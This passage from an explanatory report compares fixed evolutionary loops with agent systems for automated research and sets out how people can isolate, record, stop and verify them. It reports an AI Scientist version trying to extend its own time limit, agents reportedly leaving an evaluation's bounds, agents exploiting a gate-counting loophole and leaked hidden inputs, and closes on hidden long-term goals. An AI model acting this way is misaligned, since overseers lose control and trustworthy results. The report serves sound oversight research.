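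Part of the remaining gap may also close as models improve. To support their view that the agents lacked creative problem-solving ability, Kirgis and colleagues pointed to a test in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, failed to get better at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. That result no longer holds for newer models. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. But researchers working on an open question often lack the feedback that a game provides.

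Even with a better model, an agent that plans experiments, runs them and decides whether they are complete still needs outside evidence. If it misunderstands the question, it can build the misunderstanding into its tests, as Fable 5 did with its list of 41 runs. A more careful model will make this mistake less often, but when it does, its work may still pass its own checks.

Developers have begun to separate these jobs. The successor to AI Scientist-v2 records which result supports each claim in a paper. Lange and colleagues say that an independent audit agent, which can read the files but not change them, then looks for conclusions that go beyond the evidence or contradict it. They acknowledge that loose checks in the earlier versions could lead to weak experiments and overfitting.

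An audit like this should catch many of the faults in the first three rows of the table, because the files already contain the evidence of them. A poorly chosen dataset is harder to catch, since every number in the paper may match the logs. The new system also has an optional reviewer that can ask the writing agent to narrow or qualify its claims. Claude Opus 4.8 narrowed or qualified its claims in response to its reviewers, but the researchers who wrote the original studies still rejected both papers. They wanted better experiments, and editing the text can't provide those.

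As agents produce more ideas and papers, the shortage of people who can make such judgments worsens. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and adds that peer review will need help to keep functioning. In the two shadow evaluations, experts needed days to review the agents' work in depth, and the researchers could study only two papers.

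## Agents and fixed loops on the same tasks

Researchers can compare two systems without having experts spend days reading the results if the task is one a program can score. Several groups have used such tasks to test whether a model should run the search itself. They give a fixed loop and an agent the same task, the same evaluator and usually the same model, then compare the best scores.

An agent could outperform a fixed loop because it picks better programs to build on, learns from its own experiments, or remembers more. The systems in these tests combine these abilities in different ways.

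| System | Who directs the search | Experiments between evaluations | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve** | Fixed code | No | An archive |
| **EvoX** | A selection rule that the system can replace | No | An archive |
| **CORAL** | Several agents in parallel | Yes | Each agent's conversation, and shared files |
| **AgentDiscover** | Usually one agent | Yes | A database, tools and notes |
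| **AgenticEvolve** | One agent per island | Yes | An archive, and each agent's conversation |
| **Stateless Language Agents** | An Advisor model that assigns experiments | Yes | Records that the harness keeps |

EvoX falls between a fixed loop and an agent. It evolves its own rule for selecting programs, but replaces the rule only when a human-designed monitor detects that progress has stalled. CORAL's agents have much more freedom. They choose their own experiments and share their attempts and notes as files. Each agent keeps one long conversation, which CORAL regularly interrupts with a prompt to reflect.

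### How AgentDiscover searches

AgentDiscover's agent works in sessions, and each session has the same basic steps.

1. **Query the database.** A fresh agent receives a description of the task, a target score and a short briefing on the search so far. The database holds the code and score of every earlier candidate, the ideas behind it, the candidates it grew out of, and a lesson from each past session.
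2. **Experiment.** The agent writes and runs code in its own workspace, which doesn't contain the evaluator. Any tools it writes stay there for later sessions.
3. **Submit a candidate.** The agent names the idea and the earlier candidates it used, and predicts the score.
4. **Read the score.** A server runs the evaluator and replies with the score, the distance to the target and the number of submissions left. From the fifth submission on, the reply also warns the agent if a fresh session would be cheaper.
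5. **Restart.** After more rounds of experiments and submissions, the agent writes one lesson for the session and stops. A new agent takes over with an empty conversation but the same database and tools.

Restarting saves money because the model processes the whole conversation again at every call. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also argue that an agent tends to stick to its earlier reasoning. In their runs, a restart after more than five submissions without progress raised the chance and size of an improvement. The agents often chose when to restart, so this wasn't a controlled test.

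The agent can query the database to apply the selection rule of a fixed loop at any time. For example, a query for the best candidate under each idea applies the MAP-Elites selection rule, with ideas as the niches. The agents wrote more than 2,500 queries in all, most often to list each idea's number of tries and best score. This list can be sorted by number of tries to find neglected ideas or by score to find promising ones.

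Other queries have no equivalent in a fixed loop. On a problem about overlapping sets of numbers, the agent searched the lessons from past sessions for algorithm names. It found several that had been recommended in earlier sessions but never tried. A rule based only on scores and program features could not have found them.

An optional second agent reads the transcripts between sessions and writes advice on how to search. In 15 paired tests, a new search agent beat the previous best score within two submissions 73% of the time with this advice and 33% without it. After two more sessions, the advised run was ahead in ten pairs, level in two and behind in three. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the advice and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the search, so some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model.

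### What AgentDiscover achieved

The clearest comparison uses Anthropic's take-home kernel exercise, where fewer cycles are better. All five systems used Claude Opus 5 and had the same budget for model calls.

| System | Cycles after $25 | After $50 | After $118 | After $118, average of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDiscover** | 1,016 | 976 | 960 | 985 |
| **EvoX** | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 | 1,118.5 |
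| **CORAL** | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 | 1,149.5 |
| **OpenEvolve** | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 | 1,182 |
| **ShinkaEvolve** | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,156 | 1,404 |

AgentDiscover found a better kernel for $25 than any of the others did for $118. Its second run ended at 1,010 cycles, which still beat every run of the other systems. ShinkaEvolve's two runs ended at 1,156 and 1,652 cycles, so a single run can be misleading. CORAL did worse than EvoX in both runs, so putting agents in charge wasn't enough to beat every fixed loop on this task.

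CORAL did better in five past AtCoder programming contests, where its programs outscored those of OpenEvolve and EvoX every time for the same spending. AgentDiscover scored higher still, and its programs would have placed first against the original human competitors in all five contests. The model's training data may have included discussions of these contests, which could have inflated the ranking against humans. But all the systems used the same model, so this doesn't explain why the agents beat the loops.

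On eleven other tasks, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven and tied for best on four. This comparison is less fair because it limited each system to 100 submissions instead of limiting spending, and an agent can make many model calls and run many experiments before each submission. In eight sessions that Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined, the agent made an average of 28 calls before its first submission. Most of the other systems' scores came from the paper that introduced CORAL, which didn't report those systems' spending.

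The researchers ran AgentDiscover more than once on nine tasks, and it had the best average on all nine. On six of these, however, CORAL was the only other system they ran more than once. On two more, they compared their repeated runs with results published by CORAL's developers. The kernel exercise is therefore the only task on which they repeated the fixed loops, running each one only twice.

### An outside comparison on expert solvers

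Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, compared systems that other people had built. They gave OpenEvolve and a coding agent the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and asked each to improve solvers written by experts. Both systems received scores on practice problems. The researchers then ran the finished solvers, without further changes, on problems neither system had seen.

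In flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. In the travelling-salesman problem, the aim is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, here between 21,000 and 48,000 of them. The other two tasks come from industrial optimisation contests. Lower scores are better on all four tasks.

| Task | Measure | Expert solver | OpenEvolve | Agent |
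|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flow-shop scheduling** | Gap to the best known schedule | 2.053% | 0.910% | 1.077% |
| **Travelling salesman** | Gap to the best known tour | 2.241% | 0.041% | 0.020% |
| **Glass cutting** | Wasted glass | 5.345% | 5.345% | 5.300% |
| **Power-grid maintenance** | Gap to the best contest result | 3.20% | 2.66% | 2.41% |

OpenEvolve won on flow-shop scheduling and the agent won on the other three tasks, though some of the differences are very small. In glass cutting, OpenEvolve found nothing better than the contest-winning solver it started with. The agent improved the results on 5 of 15 problems and left the other 10 unchanged.

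The maintenance figures cover only six of the 15 problems, because the systems often failed to produce valid schedules on the rest. The agent's schedules were better on those six problems. Each system's solver produced valid schedules in 34 of 45 runs, but OpenEvolve's solved 13 problems at least once and the agent's solved 12.

The researchers ran each finished solver three or ten times per problem, but this doesn't show how much a second search would have differed from the first. Gupta and colleagues found that chance alone can easily reorder harnesses in small comparisons, and the results in the table could change in the same way if each system searched again. The two systems may also have used different amounts of computing, because the researchers limited the number of full evaluations but not the work done between them.

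### When changing one number does as well

The travelling-salesman solver keeps a population of tours, 300 by default, and combines them to make new ones. Lv and colleagues reduced the population to 100 and changed nothing else, which cut the gap on the unseen problems from 2.241% to 0.0143%. None of the agents they tested, including three that used other models, did better, and the best of them reached 0.0144%.

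On the practice problems, all four agents had beaten this simple change, but their extra improvements didn't carry over to the larger problems, where the agent using GPT-6 Astra went from first place to last. All four agents kept the solver's core method and changed other parts, such as the population size and how the search starts. The agents saved an engineer the work of finding a good setting, but a short series of tests on population size might have found one too.

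The results on flow-shop scheduling are more favourable to agents. Three agents also wrote solvers without starting code, and all three solvers beat the best known schedules on average on the unseen problems. The DeepSeek agent's new solver was 0.456% better than those schedules, while its improved version of the expert solver was 1.077% worse. The starting code may have kept the agent working on a weaker design.

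Solvers written from scratch did poorly on most of the harder tasks. The best one for glass cutting wasted 18.7% of the glass, compared with 5.3% for the contest winner. The best one for truck loading had costs about 22% above the best contest results, compared with 0.4% for the expert solver. The agents' truck-loading plans were always valid, so the difficulty was finding cheap ones.

Grid maintenance was an exception. The new solvers produced valid schedules far more reliably than the expert solver, and two of the three also found better schedules on the six shared problems. Lv and colleagues didn't have OpenEvolve start from scratch, so these results show what agents can build but not whether a fixed loop would do worse.

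### The value of experiments between evaluations

AgentDiscover and OpenEvolve differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate one of these differences. Its system keeps the islands and archive of evolutionary search but puts a persistent agent in charge of each island. The agent can read any archived program, choose which one to build on, and write and run up to ten experiments before each submission.

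The researchers then removed only the agents' ability to run experiments. The agents still kept their conversations, chose their starting programs and received scores for their submissions.

One task was to pack items into bins as they arrive, scored by the percentage of bins used above a theoretical minimum. The other was to schedule jobs in a workshop, scored by average lateness relative to a published rule, so a score of 1 means jobs were as late as under that rule. The table gives averages of five runs, and lower is better.

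| Task and model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bin packing, DeepSeek** | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% |
| **Bin packing, GLM** | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% |
| **Bin packing, Qwen** | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% |
| **Workshop, DeepSeek** | 0.840 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| **Workshop, GLM** | 0.847 | 0.928 | 0.931 |
| **Workshop, Qwen** | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.978 |

The full system had the best average in all six rows, and nine of its 12 advantages over the other two versions were statistically significant. Without experiments, the agents did no better than OpenEvolve overall, and none of the six differences between them was significant, though five runs may be too few to detect a moderate difference. Still, being able to choose programs and remember past attempts seems to have helped little here until the agents could also test their ideas.

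One submission shows how the experiments helped. Each bin holds 150 units and each item takes between 20 and 100. The starting program used the standard Best Fit rule, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The agent generated 400 test sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with fewer than 20 units left, where no item can fit. It also found that bins with more free space end up wasting only about 7 to 11 units on average.

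Suppose a 40-unit item arrives, and the only bins with room for it have 55 and 90 units free. Best Fit would choose the first and leave 15 units that nothing can fill. The agent's new rule would choose the second and leave 50 units, of which only about 9 would probably be wasted. The agent tuned the rule on its own sequences before submitting it, and this one submission cut the excess on the hidden problems from 6.55% to 5.39%. A model inside OpenEvolve could have proposed the same rule, but only by guessing the waste figures or using evaluations to test them.

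The full system also spent about 2.5 to 13 times as much on model calls as the version without experiments, but its average cost per run never exceeded $4.50. For the same spending, it beat OpenEvolve with two of the three models and did about equally well with GLM. With DeepSeek, OpenEvolve cost more than the full system because the model couldn't run code and so reasoned at great length before each answer. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether the version without experiments could catch up if it had the full system's budget.

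They also tried to recover 12 known equations from data, with one run per equation. The full system found the right structure for 11 of them. The version without experiments found six and cost nearly twice as much. One equation describes a population whose growth rises and falls at a fixed frequency, and the evaluator's fitting routine usually got that frequency wrong. Two of the full system's three agents scanned a range of frequencies and submitted the correct equation on their first try. Without experiments, the system had to test frequencies by submitting them. It started doing this at its 54th submission and found a close enough value at its 107th.

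This last comparison makes the full system look more efficient than it was, because its agents could score candidates themselves on the data that the evaluator used. In the packing and scheduling tasks, the evaluator's problems were hidden, but the task descriptions explained how to generate similar ones, which made useful experiments easy to design. The three models were also small and fast, so the benefit could be larger or smaller with stronger models.

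### What happens over a billion tokens

Zhang and colleagues ran four systems on the kernel task for a billion tokens each, using GPT-5.5. They also changed EvoX so that a new coding agent wrote each candidate. Every system could therefore use tools, which makes this a closer test of whether an agent or a fixed loop should direct the search.

EvoX's kernels averaged 1,343 cycles over three runs and CORAL's averaged 1,350. CORAL's results varied too much for a seven-cycle difference to be meaningful. Once both systems could run code, using agents rather than an evolutionary loop to direct the search made no measurable difference on this task.

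The two systems also ran once each on eight other tasks. CORAL scored higher on all four large software projects, including a compiler for the Lua language (91 against 65). EvoX scored higher on three kernels for graphics chips and on a cryptography problem (55 against 38). Agents that keep a long history may be better suited to large projects, where one feature builds on another, but one run per task is too few to establish this.

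The researchers' own system, Stateless Language Agents, had the best final score on all nine tasks. On the kernel exercise, it averaged 1,112 cycles, and its worst run beat the best run of any other system. It gives agents less control than CORAL does, because an Advisor agent assigns experiments to three Worker agents and every call starts a new conversation.

CORAL's problems help explain why the stateless system might work. In the CORAL run that stopped improving at 231 million tokens, restarting the agents changed little because they returned to the conversations in which they had decided their kernels were optimal. In another run, two agents built the same feature even though one had posted a note claiming it. In the stateless system, the Advisor can give the Workers different jobs, and no Worker carries forward an earlier decision to stop.

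Workers did worse when they could all read the full history and each other's programs. A billion-token run with this change ended at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than the usual average, while continuations of only 100 million tokens ended 5 to 11 cycles worse. The billion-token result comes from one run, and every version tested still started each call with a new conversation. The tests therefore show the value of selecting what agents see, but they don't directly address whether agents should keep their conversations.

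Short tests can also give the wrong ranking. On all four software projects, the stateless system trailed the best rival after a quarter of the budget but led at the end. On Dart to Haskell, for example, it went from trailing 15 to 27 to leading 45 to 39. Most published comparisons, including those of AgentDiscover, use much smaller budgets, so their rankings might not hold in longer runs.

Adding agents saves time more reliably than money. The kernel run took 98 hours with one Worker and 15 hours with 15 Workers, and the final scores were within two cycles of each other. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that four agents reached good solutions sooner than one, but saw no clear difference between the two at equal spending.

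Nobody has compared AgentDiscover directly with Stateless Language Agents. Both used the kernel exercise, but with different models and budgets, so AgentDiscover's result of 960 cycles doesn't show that it is better.

### The Bitter Lesson argument

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that can use more computing power. Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply this to program search. People who fix a search strategy before the run assume that they understand the problem better than the model will. A model that can use many strategies could instead choose among them and switch as results come in. This flexibility is more attractive because Gupta and colleagues found no fixed harness that reliably beat a simple baseline.

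The argument supports giving models more control, but it isn't clearly an argument against evolutionary search. Sutton's essay names search as one of the general methods that improve with more computing. AlphaEvolve's loop uses little knowledge about any particular problem, and a better model writes better candidates. Most of the human knowledge is in the rules for choosing which programs to show the model, and those rules can be very simple.

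AgentDiscover also depends heavily on people's decisions about what the database records, what the server returns to the agent after each submission and when to suggest a restart. Stateless Language Agents has even more structure and beat CORAL, whose agents have more freedom. The results so far suggest letting models choose and run experiments while ordinary code keeps the records and limits what each model has to read.

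If the Bitter Lesson applies here, an agent's advantage over a fixed loop should grow as models improve. No experiment has tested this properly, but researchers have compared CORAL and EvoX on the kernel exercise with three models, which allows a rough check. With GPT-5.5, CORAL's kernels were on average seven cycles slower than EvoX's. With Claude Opus 4.8, CORAL's kernel was 23 cycles faster, and with Claude Opus 5, its kernels were on average 31 cycles slower. These results don't show a growing advantage for agents, though the budgets and settings differed.

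Smith reports evidence against agent loops. He built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, write the code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. The agent wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. Smith then ran a preregistered test of ten versions of the loop. Seven failed to beat independent samples from the same model with the same prompt. The full version did worse than blind sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

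Smith concludes that the developers of evolutionary systems were right to rely on populations of programs and external selection. But the best version in his tests was also a loop, and it showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. His results therefore count more against making an agent follow a human-written procedure than against letting it decide what to do, and in that respect they fit the Bitter Lesson quite well. They come from a single task with decades of published methods, many of which the model had probably seen in training.

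### How far to trust the comparisons

AgentDiscover, AgenticEvolve and Stateless Language Agents each came first in tests run by their own developers. Lv and colleagues, who had no system of their own in the comparison, got mixed results. People usually know how to get the best out of a system they built, so this difference doesn't mean that the developers were unfair. Gideoni and colleagues had already found that a more detailed prompt could make ShinkaEvolve look much better.

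Default settings can put the other systems at a further disadvantage. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used default settings for the baselines they ran themselves, and Zhang and colleagues left their rivals' search methods unmodified. Peng and colleagues changed several of OpenEvolve's settings because the defaults made little sense for a short run. The default population was 1,000 programs, but a run would produce only 180, and programs would have moved between islands at most once. Their agents still won, which makes their result more convincing.

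Matching the budgets of agents and fixed loops is also difficult. Allowing both the same number of submissions favours agents, which can do a lot of work between submissions. Allowing both the same spending on model calls is fairer, but it usually leaves out the cost of running the agent's experiments. That cost hardly matters for a simulated kernel that runs in moments, but it could determine which system is cheaper if each experiment occupied a GPU for hours.

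All of these systems also need an evaluator that scores each candidate automatically. The comparisons are therefore little evidence of whether agents would do better than fixed loops on work like the AI Scientist's, where a reviewer may object to the experiments an agent chooses to run.

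## What people can inspect, limit and stop in each design

The comparisons so far rank systems by score. A laboratory that runs one of these systems also needs to find out what it did, keep it within limits and stop it if something goes wrong. The table compares the four systems from the first section on six properties that affect how easily people can do these things.

| | AlphaEvolve | AgentDiscover | Co-Scientist | AI Scientist-v2 |
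|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | A scoring program | A scoring program and a target score | A request in ordinary language | A broad theme, from which a model picks the question |
| **What the models can change** | Code between two markers | Files in one folder, and new database entries | The pool of hypotheses | Experiment code, choice of data, figures and text |
| **Memory** | Archive of programs | Database, tools and notes | Hypotheses, reviews and ratings | Tree of experiments |
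| **Records** | Programs and scores | Submissions, queries and transcripts | Reviews and match results | Plan, code, errors and results of each experiment |
| **Output** | A program | A program | A ranked list with reasons | A paper |
| **First step that needs a person** | Putting the program to use | Putting the program to use | Running the laboratory tests | Submitting the paper |

None of the four systems requires a person to approve each candidate or experiment. People mainly set the goal before the run and decide what to do with the output afterwards.

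### Stating the goal

AlphaEvolve's users state their goal as an `evaluate` function. Before the search begins, they can test the function on a good solution, a bad one and an invalid one to see whether the scores make sense. AgentDiscover's users can test theirs the same way.

Co-Scientist takes requests in ordinary language, which can be a simple statement or a document of tens of thousands of tokens, with hundreds of papers attached (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025). By default, hypotheses must fit the request and be plausible, new, testable and safe, and scientists can add their own criteria. A model decides whether hypotheses meet these criteria, so nobody can check in advance exactly how it will apply them. But scientists can ask for things that nobody knows how to score, and they can refine the request after reading the first hypotheses.

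For the workshop trial, people gave AI Scientist-v2 only a theme, and a model chose the questions. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, researchers prompted the model in the 2024 version to act like a doctoral student who wanted to publish something significant. The prompt described the kind of output they wanted but did not define a good result.

### Limiting what the system can touch

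AlphaEvolve's models only return text. The surrounding code applies their edits only inside the blocks the user marked. A model can't open a file or run a command, so people mainly have to isolate the programs it writes.

AgentDiscover's agent can write and run any code, so its developers had to build limits around it. The agent works in a container, a closed-off environment that holds only its own folder and the task's public files. The evaluator and the database are on a server outside the container. When the agent submits a candidate, the server copies a single file from the agent's folder and runs the copy in a second container, with network access switched off where the container software allows it. The server also fetches any hidden test data before the first candidate exists and stores it where no agent can see it.

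The agent can read anything in the database, but the database rejects queries that would change the data. The agent can add to it only through three tools, which name an idea, submit a candidate or store the session's lesson. The server checks that each tool receives only the kinds of input it allows. The agent can therefore record a bad idea or a misleading lesson, but it can't delete a failed attempt or edit its own score.

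The limit on internet use is weaker. Farahbakhsh and colleagues remove the agent's web tools by default, but its container stays connected to the network so that the agent can reach its language model. The prompt forbids the agent to look up other people's results by any route, so the limit depends partly on the agent following instructions. Agents don't always stay within such limits. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had left the bounds of an evaluation in July.

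Isolation also does nothing about an evaluator that accepts invalid outputs, as several of those described earlier did.

Co-Scientist can't run laboratory experiments, so the main physical danger is that it proposes something harmful and a person carries it out. AI Scientist-v2 writes and runs its own code and can download public datasets, so it needs isolation, much like AgentDiscover. The earlier version tried to extend its own time limit, which shows why such limits should be in code that the system can't edit.

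### Records that an agent can't rewrite

A fixed loop is easy to record because every candidate goes through the same steps. For each program, Pelleriti and colleagues stored the full code, the parent program, the model's prompt, the evaluator's output and the software needed to rerun it. Their 121 runs involved 18,400 model calls, and they left out any run they couldn't replay.

With a replayable record, researchers can test an explanation of why a program improved. If someone thinks a new starting layout raised a circle-packing score, they can remove the layout, rerun the evaluator and see whether the score falls. They can also give the original prompt to a different model. But the four open systems in the study each logged different parts of the search, so the researchers had to convert the logs to a common format. Fixed loops make complete records possible, but developers still have to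 save those records.

An agent's records are harder to interpret because some of them are its own account of what it did. AgentDiscover's database stores these accounts as claims, separate from the record of what the agent retrieved. When the agent submits a program, it declares which earlier candidates it built on and which files it used. Separate code then reads the session's transcript and records which candidates and files the agent actually retrieved. If the agent claimed that its new kernel grew out of candidate 12, but the transcript showed that it had opened only candidate 30, anyone checking the run could find the mismatch with a query. The agent's instructions state that the platform records what it reads.

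The agent must also predict each candidate's score before submitting it, so it can't claim afterwards that it expected a surprising result. The server identifies which session made each request instead of relying on the agent's report. A record that the agent retrieved a program doesn't prove that the agent used it, but these records are much better evidence than the agent's own summary.

AI Scientist-v2 also keeps a record of every experiment: the plan, the code, any error message, the running time, the measurements, another model's criticism of the code and the comments on the plots. These records are enough to investigate many mistakes, but the finished paper contains only a small part of them.

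### Stopping a run and approving the next step

People can stop a fixed loop between rounds and lose little, because the archive already holds every scored program worth keeping. AgentDiscover achieves something similar by dividing its search into sessions, each with a maximum number of submissions and a time limit. When the time runs out, the session ends even if the agent is still working. The agent then can't write its lesson, but the database keeps every candidate it submitted. Co-Scientist saves its state at intervals, so it can restart after a failure.

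Stopping a run is only useful if someone notices a reason to do it, and Co-Scientist gives scientists more ways to step in than the other systems do. They can:

- change the research goal after seeing the first results
- review hypotheses themselves, and the system then uses their reviews
- enter their own hypotheses in the tournament
- direct the system to a particular line of research or set of papers

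The system keeps working if the scientist does none of this. In the three biomedical studies, though, experts guided the system and decided which experiments to run first.

Co-Scientist also reviews its hypotheses for safety. The Reflection agent includes a preliminary safety and ethics review in its first quick check, and it can discard a hypothesis at that point. Checking only the scientist's request wouldn't be enough, because a harmless goal can lead to a dangerous hypothesis. For a preliminary safety test, Gottweis and colleagues assembled 1,200 adversarial research goals on 40 scientific topics. Language models helped write them, so the set may miss requests that an experienced, determined person would think of.

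A scientist can reject a dangerous or foolish proposal from the system, but if the scientist wants to do harm, the automatic safety review has to stop them. That review uses the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the hypothesis, so both may miss the same danger.

In the AI Scientist's workshop trial, the outside approvals, the reviewers' right to opt out and the plan to withdraw the papers protected the reviewers and the scientific literature. None of these safeguards is part of the software, and the code is public, so someone else could use it to write and submit papers without telling anyone. The researchers warn that automated papers could overwhelm peer review and inflate people's research records.

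### Is a fixed loop easier to oversee?

The table shows some clear advantages of a fixed loop. People state its goal exactly, its models can change only a small part of the code, and every candidate leaves a similar record. There are three serious objections to the claim that these features make a fixed loop easier to oversee.

**Nobody may understand the winning program.** AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines, and programs often become more complicated during a search. On the mathematical problems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically about a third longer than the starting program, with 70% more numerical constants. A reader would have to guess why many of those constants are there.

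Still, people can often check a result without understanding the program that found it. They can test the 4×4 multiplication method with 4,096 checks, however strange the search program was. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how AlphaEvolve searched for "gadgets", finite structures that mathematicians use to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. The new gadgets were far more complex than the known ones, but they led to new theorems because an existing mathematical framework turns a suitable gadget into a general result.

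This reply is weaker for software that has to keep working in new conditions. No set of tests covers every future workload in a data centre, so engineers need to predict how a scheduling rule will behave, which is much easier if they can read it. Google's engineers had this in mind when they preferred a rule of a few lines to a neural network. Users can encourage readable programs by marking only a small block for editing or by including simplicity in the score. The programs for the contest tasks stayed about the same length, so programs don't always grow.

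**There are too many candidates to read.** The runs in Pelleriti and colleagues' study produced 10,672 different programs. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 22 working weeks to read them all.

But a person could start with the four to six edits that typically led to the best program, and read those in half an hour at the same speed. Google DeepMind (2025) published the changes behind its matrix multiplication search as a list. A model can sort the rest and pick out unusual edits for people to read. In Pelleriti and colleagues' study, the judge model's labels exactly matched a human's on about 75% of 200 sampled edits, which is accurate enough to decide what to read first but not to replace the human reader.

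Someone who reads only the winning program's ancestors can still miss the source of an exploit. In the load-balancing exploit, some programs printed hidden inputs that later ones used, and a program that leaks data this way doesn't have to be an ancestor of the one that benefits. People therefore also need automatic checks on every candidate. Agents may submit fewer programs, but an agent can make dozens of model calls before it submits anything, and a careful reviewer might want to read all of them.

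**A precise score can still be wrong.** This is the strongest of the three objections, because the sorting-network evaluator gave precise scores even though its range had been entered backwards. A score with four decimal places can also make people more confident than they should be.

When someone finds a mistake in an evaluator program, they can correct a few lines and rescore every stored program. If a model judge is biased, there may be no line to correct, and people might have to review all its past decisions. But someone has to notice the evaluator's mistake first, and running the evaluator won't reveal a consideration that its author forgot.

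A plain-language hypothesis makes some of these omissions easier to spot. A liver specialist who reads Co-Scientist's case for a drug can object that it would be toxic at the necessary dose, even if nobody mentioned toxicity in the request. The specialist can also question the mechanism before anyone pays for an experiment. A paper also describes the method and earlier work, so readers can ask whether the question was worth studying. A cycle count doesn't contain the information readers need to raise these objections.

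Hypotheses and papers are usually easier to understand than evolved programs, but they are harder to check and may be false. In the tests by Lee and colleagues described earlier, most agent-written papers didn't match their own code. People who rely on an agent's hypotheses or papers therefore need access to the underlying records.

On balance, a fixed loop with a good evaluator is easier to limit and audit than an agent. But much of this advantage comes from the evaluator, and AgentDiscover has one too. Its isolation and records restore much of the control that its agent's freedom would otherwise take away. The remaining difference is that a fixed loop has many limits simply because its models can't act, while an agent's developers have to anticipate and block each way around the rules.

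### Agents that have to prove their results

Recent work on quantum algorithms shows that people can give agents a lot of freedom and still check their results strictly. Quantum computers store information in qubits and process it with circuits made of basic operations called gates. Many useful circuits are too large to run on today's quantum computers or simulate on ordinary ones, so an evaluator can't test a candidate by running it.

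One way around this is to choose circuits that are easier to check. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes using an evolutionary framework to design circuits for tasks such as arithmetic. In Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), Claude received eight plain-language specifications and an evaluator that checked and scored each design. On seven of the eight tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer of the most resource-intensive gates than the best earlier ones.

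Google DeepMind's researchers instead used formal proof, which lets them accept circuits that no computer can test. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps of the work.

1. **Write the specification.** Researchers use the proof language Lean to state what the circuit must do and how to count its cost. They leave blanks for the circuit, its cost and the proofs.
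2. **Launch the agents.** Teams of agents receive general instructions to reduce the cost, without hints about how to do it.
3. **Search and share.** The agents choose their own methods. Teams share results and dead ends on a wiki and discuss unproved ideas at scheduled online conferences.
4. **Verify.** A separate program checks each submission against the original specification.

The agents can edit the files in their workspace, so an agent could change a definition or add an assumption and then give a valid proof of an easier theorem. In the last step, the verifier therefore checks the proof and also confirms that the theorems, definitions and permitted assumptions match the researchers' version.

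One task was to simulate how hydrogen fuel slows down a fast particle in a fusion reaction, with 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons. The specification required the circuit to be accurate to within a set error for every physically allowed state of the electrons. It scored circuits mainly by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates, which need especially large resources on error-corrected machines. The agents' best circuit used 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650, and its score was 11.8 times lower than the published design's. They also lowered the score 8.2-fold for a photochemistry simulation and 2.5-fold for a drug-metabolism calculation. These circuits are still far too large for the first error-corrected quantum computers.

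Tests remained useful where they were possible. In a search for a circuit that computes the arcsine function, the agents began with a restricted type of circuit that an ordinary computer can check in seconds. They cut the circuit's cost to about 1/260 of the best published figure. The researchers then lifted the restriction and required proofs, because tests could no longer check the circuits, and the cost fell by another 11%.

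Proof also let the teams build on one another's work without anyone reviewing the code by hand. When the teams could use both the wiki and the conferences, an average of 39% of the cost reduction across the three scientific simulations came from ideas that began in another team. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. Reading them at one line per second would take a person about 35 days without a break. Because software checks the proofs, people can concentrate on whether the proved statements describe the protection they want.

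Writing a good specification is still difficult. In the quantum project, some agents found a loophole in how a specification counted gates and used it to improve the official score without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, so the researchers and the agent teams had to revise the specification. A specification can also rule out good solutions. The photochemistry specification required the circuit to work even on physically impossible inputs, to match the earlier design. The drug metabolism specification fixed how the circuit represents the molecule, although better representations had produced much of the field's recent progress. Shirobokov and colleagues point out that agents can't improve on a specification, so researchers still have to choose it well.

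Requiring proofs lets people control which results they accept, but not what the agents do while they search. An agent that has to prove its circuit correct could still misuse a network connection, so it also needs to be isolated. The method works only when people can write the goal as a theorem. They can do this for a circuit's accuracy and gate count, but not for whether a drug will reduce scarring in a patient's liver.

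## Whether short model calls avoid long-term goals

Isolation limits what an agent can do during a run, but it doesn't change the agent's underlying model. If training has given that model a hidden goal, the model may behave well under supervision and pursue the goal later in a less secure setting. A goal here means an outcome that the model steers towards in many situations, such as getting a high score or staying in operation.

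A fixed loop might remove the need for a model like that. The argument has four steps:

1. Training a model on the outcomes of long tasks can give it goals that reach beyond those tasks.
2. A fixed loop needs only a model that makes one short proposal at a time.
3. The code around the model has no goals of its own.
4. The loop can do enough research to replace agents.

If all four are true, a laboratory could automate research without training a model on tasks that might give it long-term goals. The evidence is stronger for some of the four than for others.

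| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| **Training on long tasks can create lasting goals** | Experiments show strategies that span a whole task, but only argument suggests that goals outlast it |
| **The loop needs only short proposals** | Good evidence, but laboratories often call models that also work as agents |
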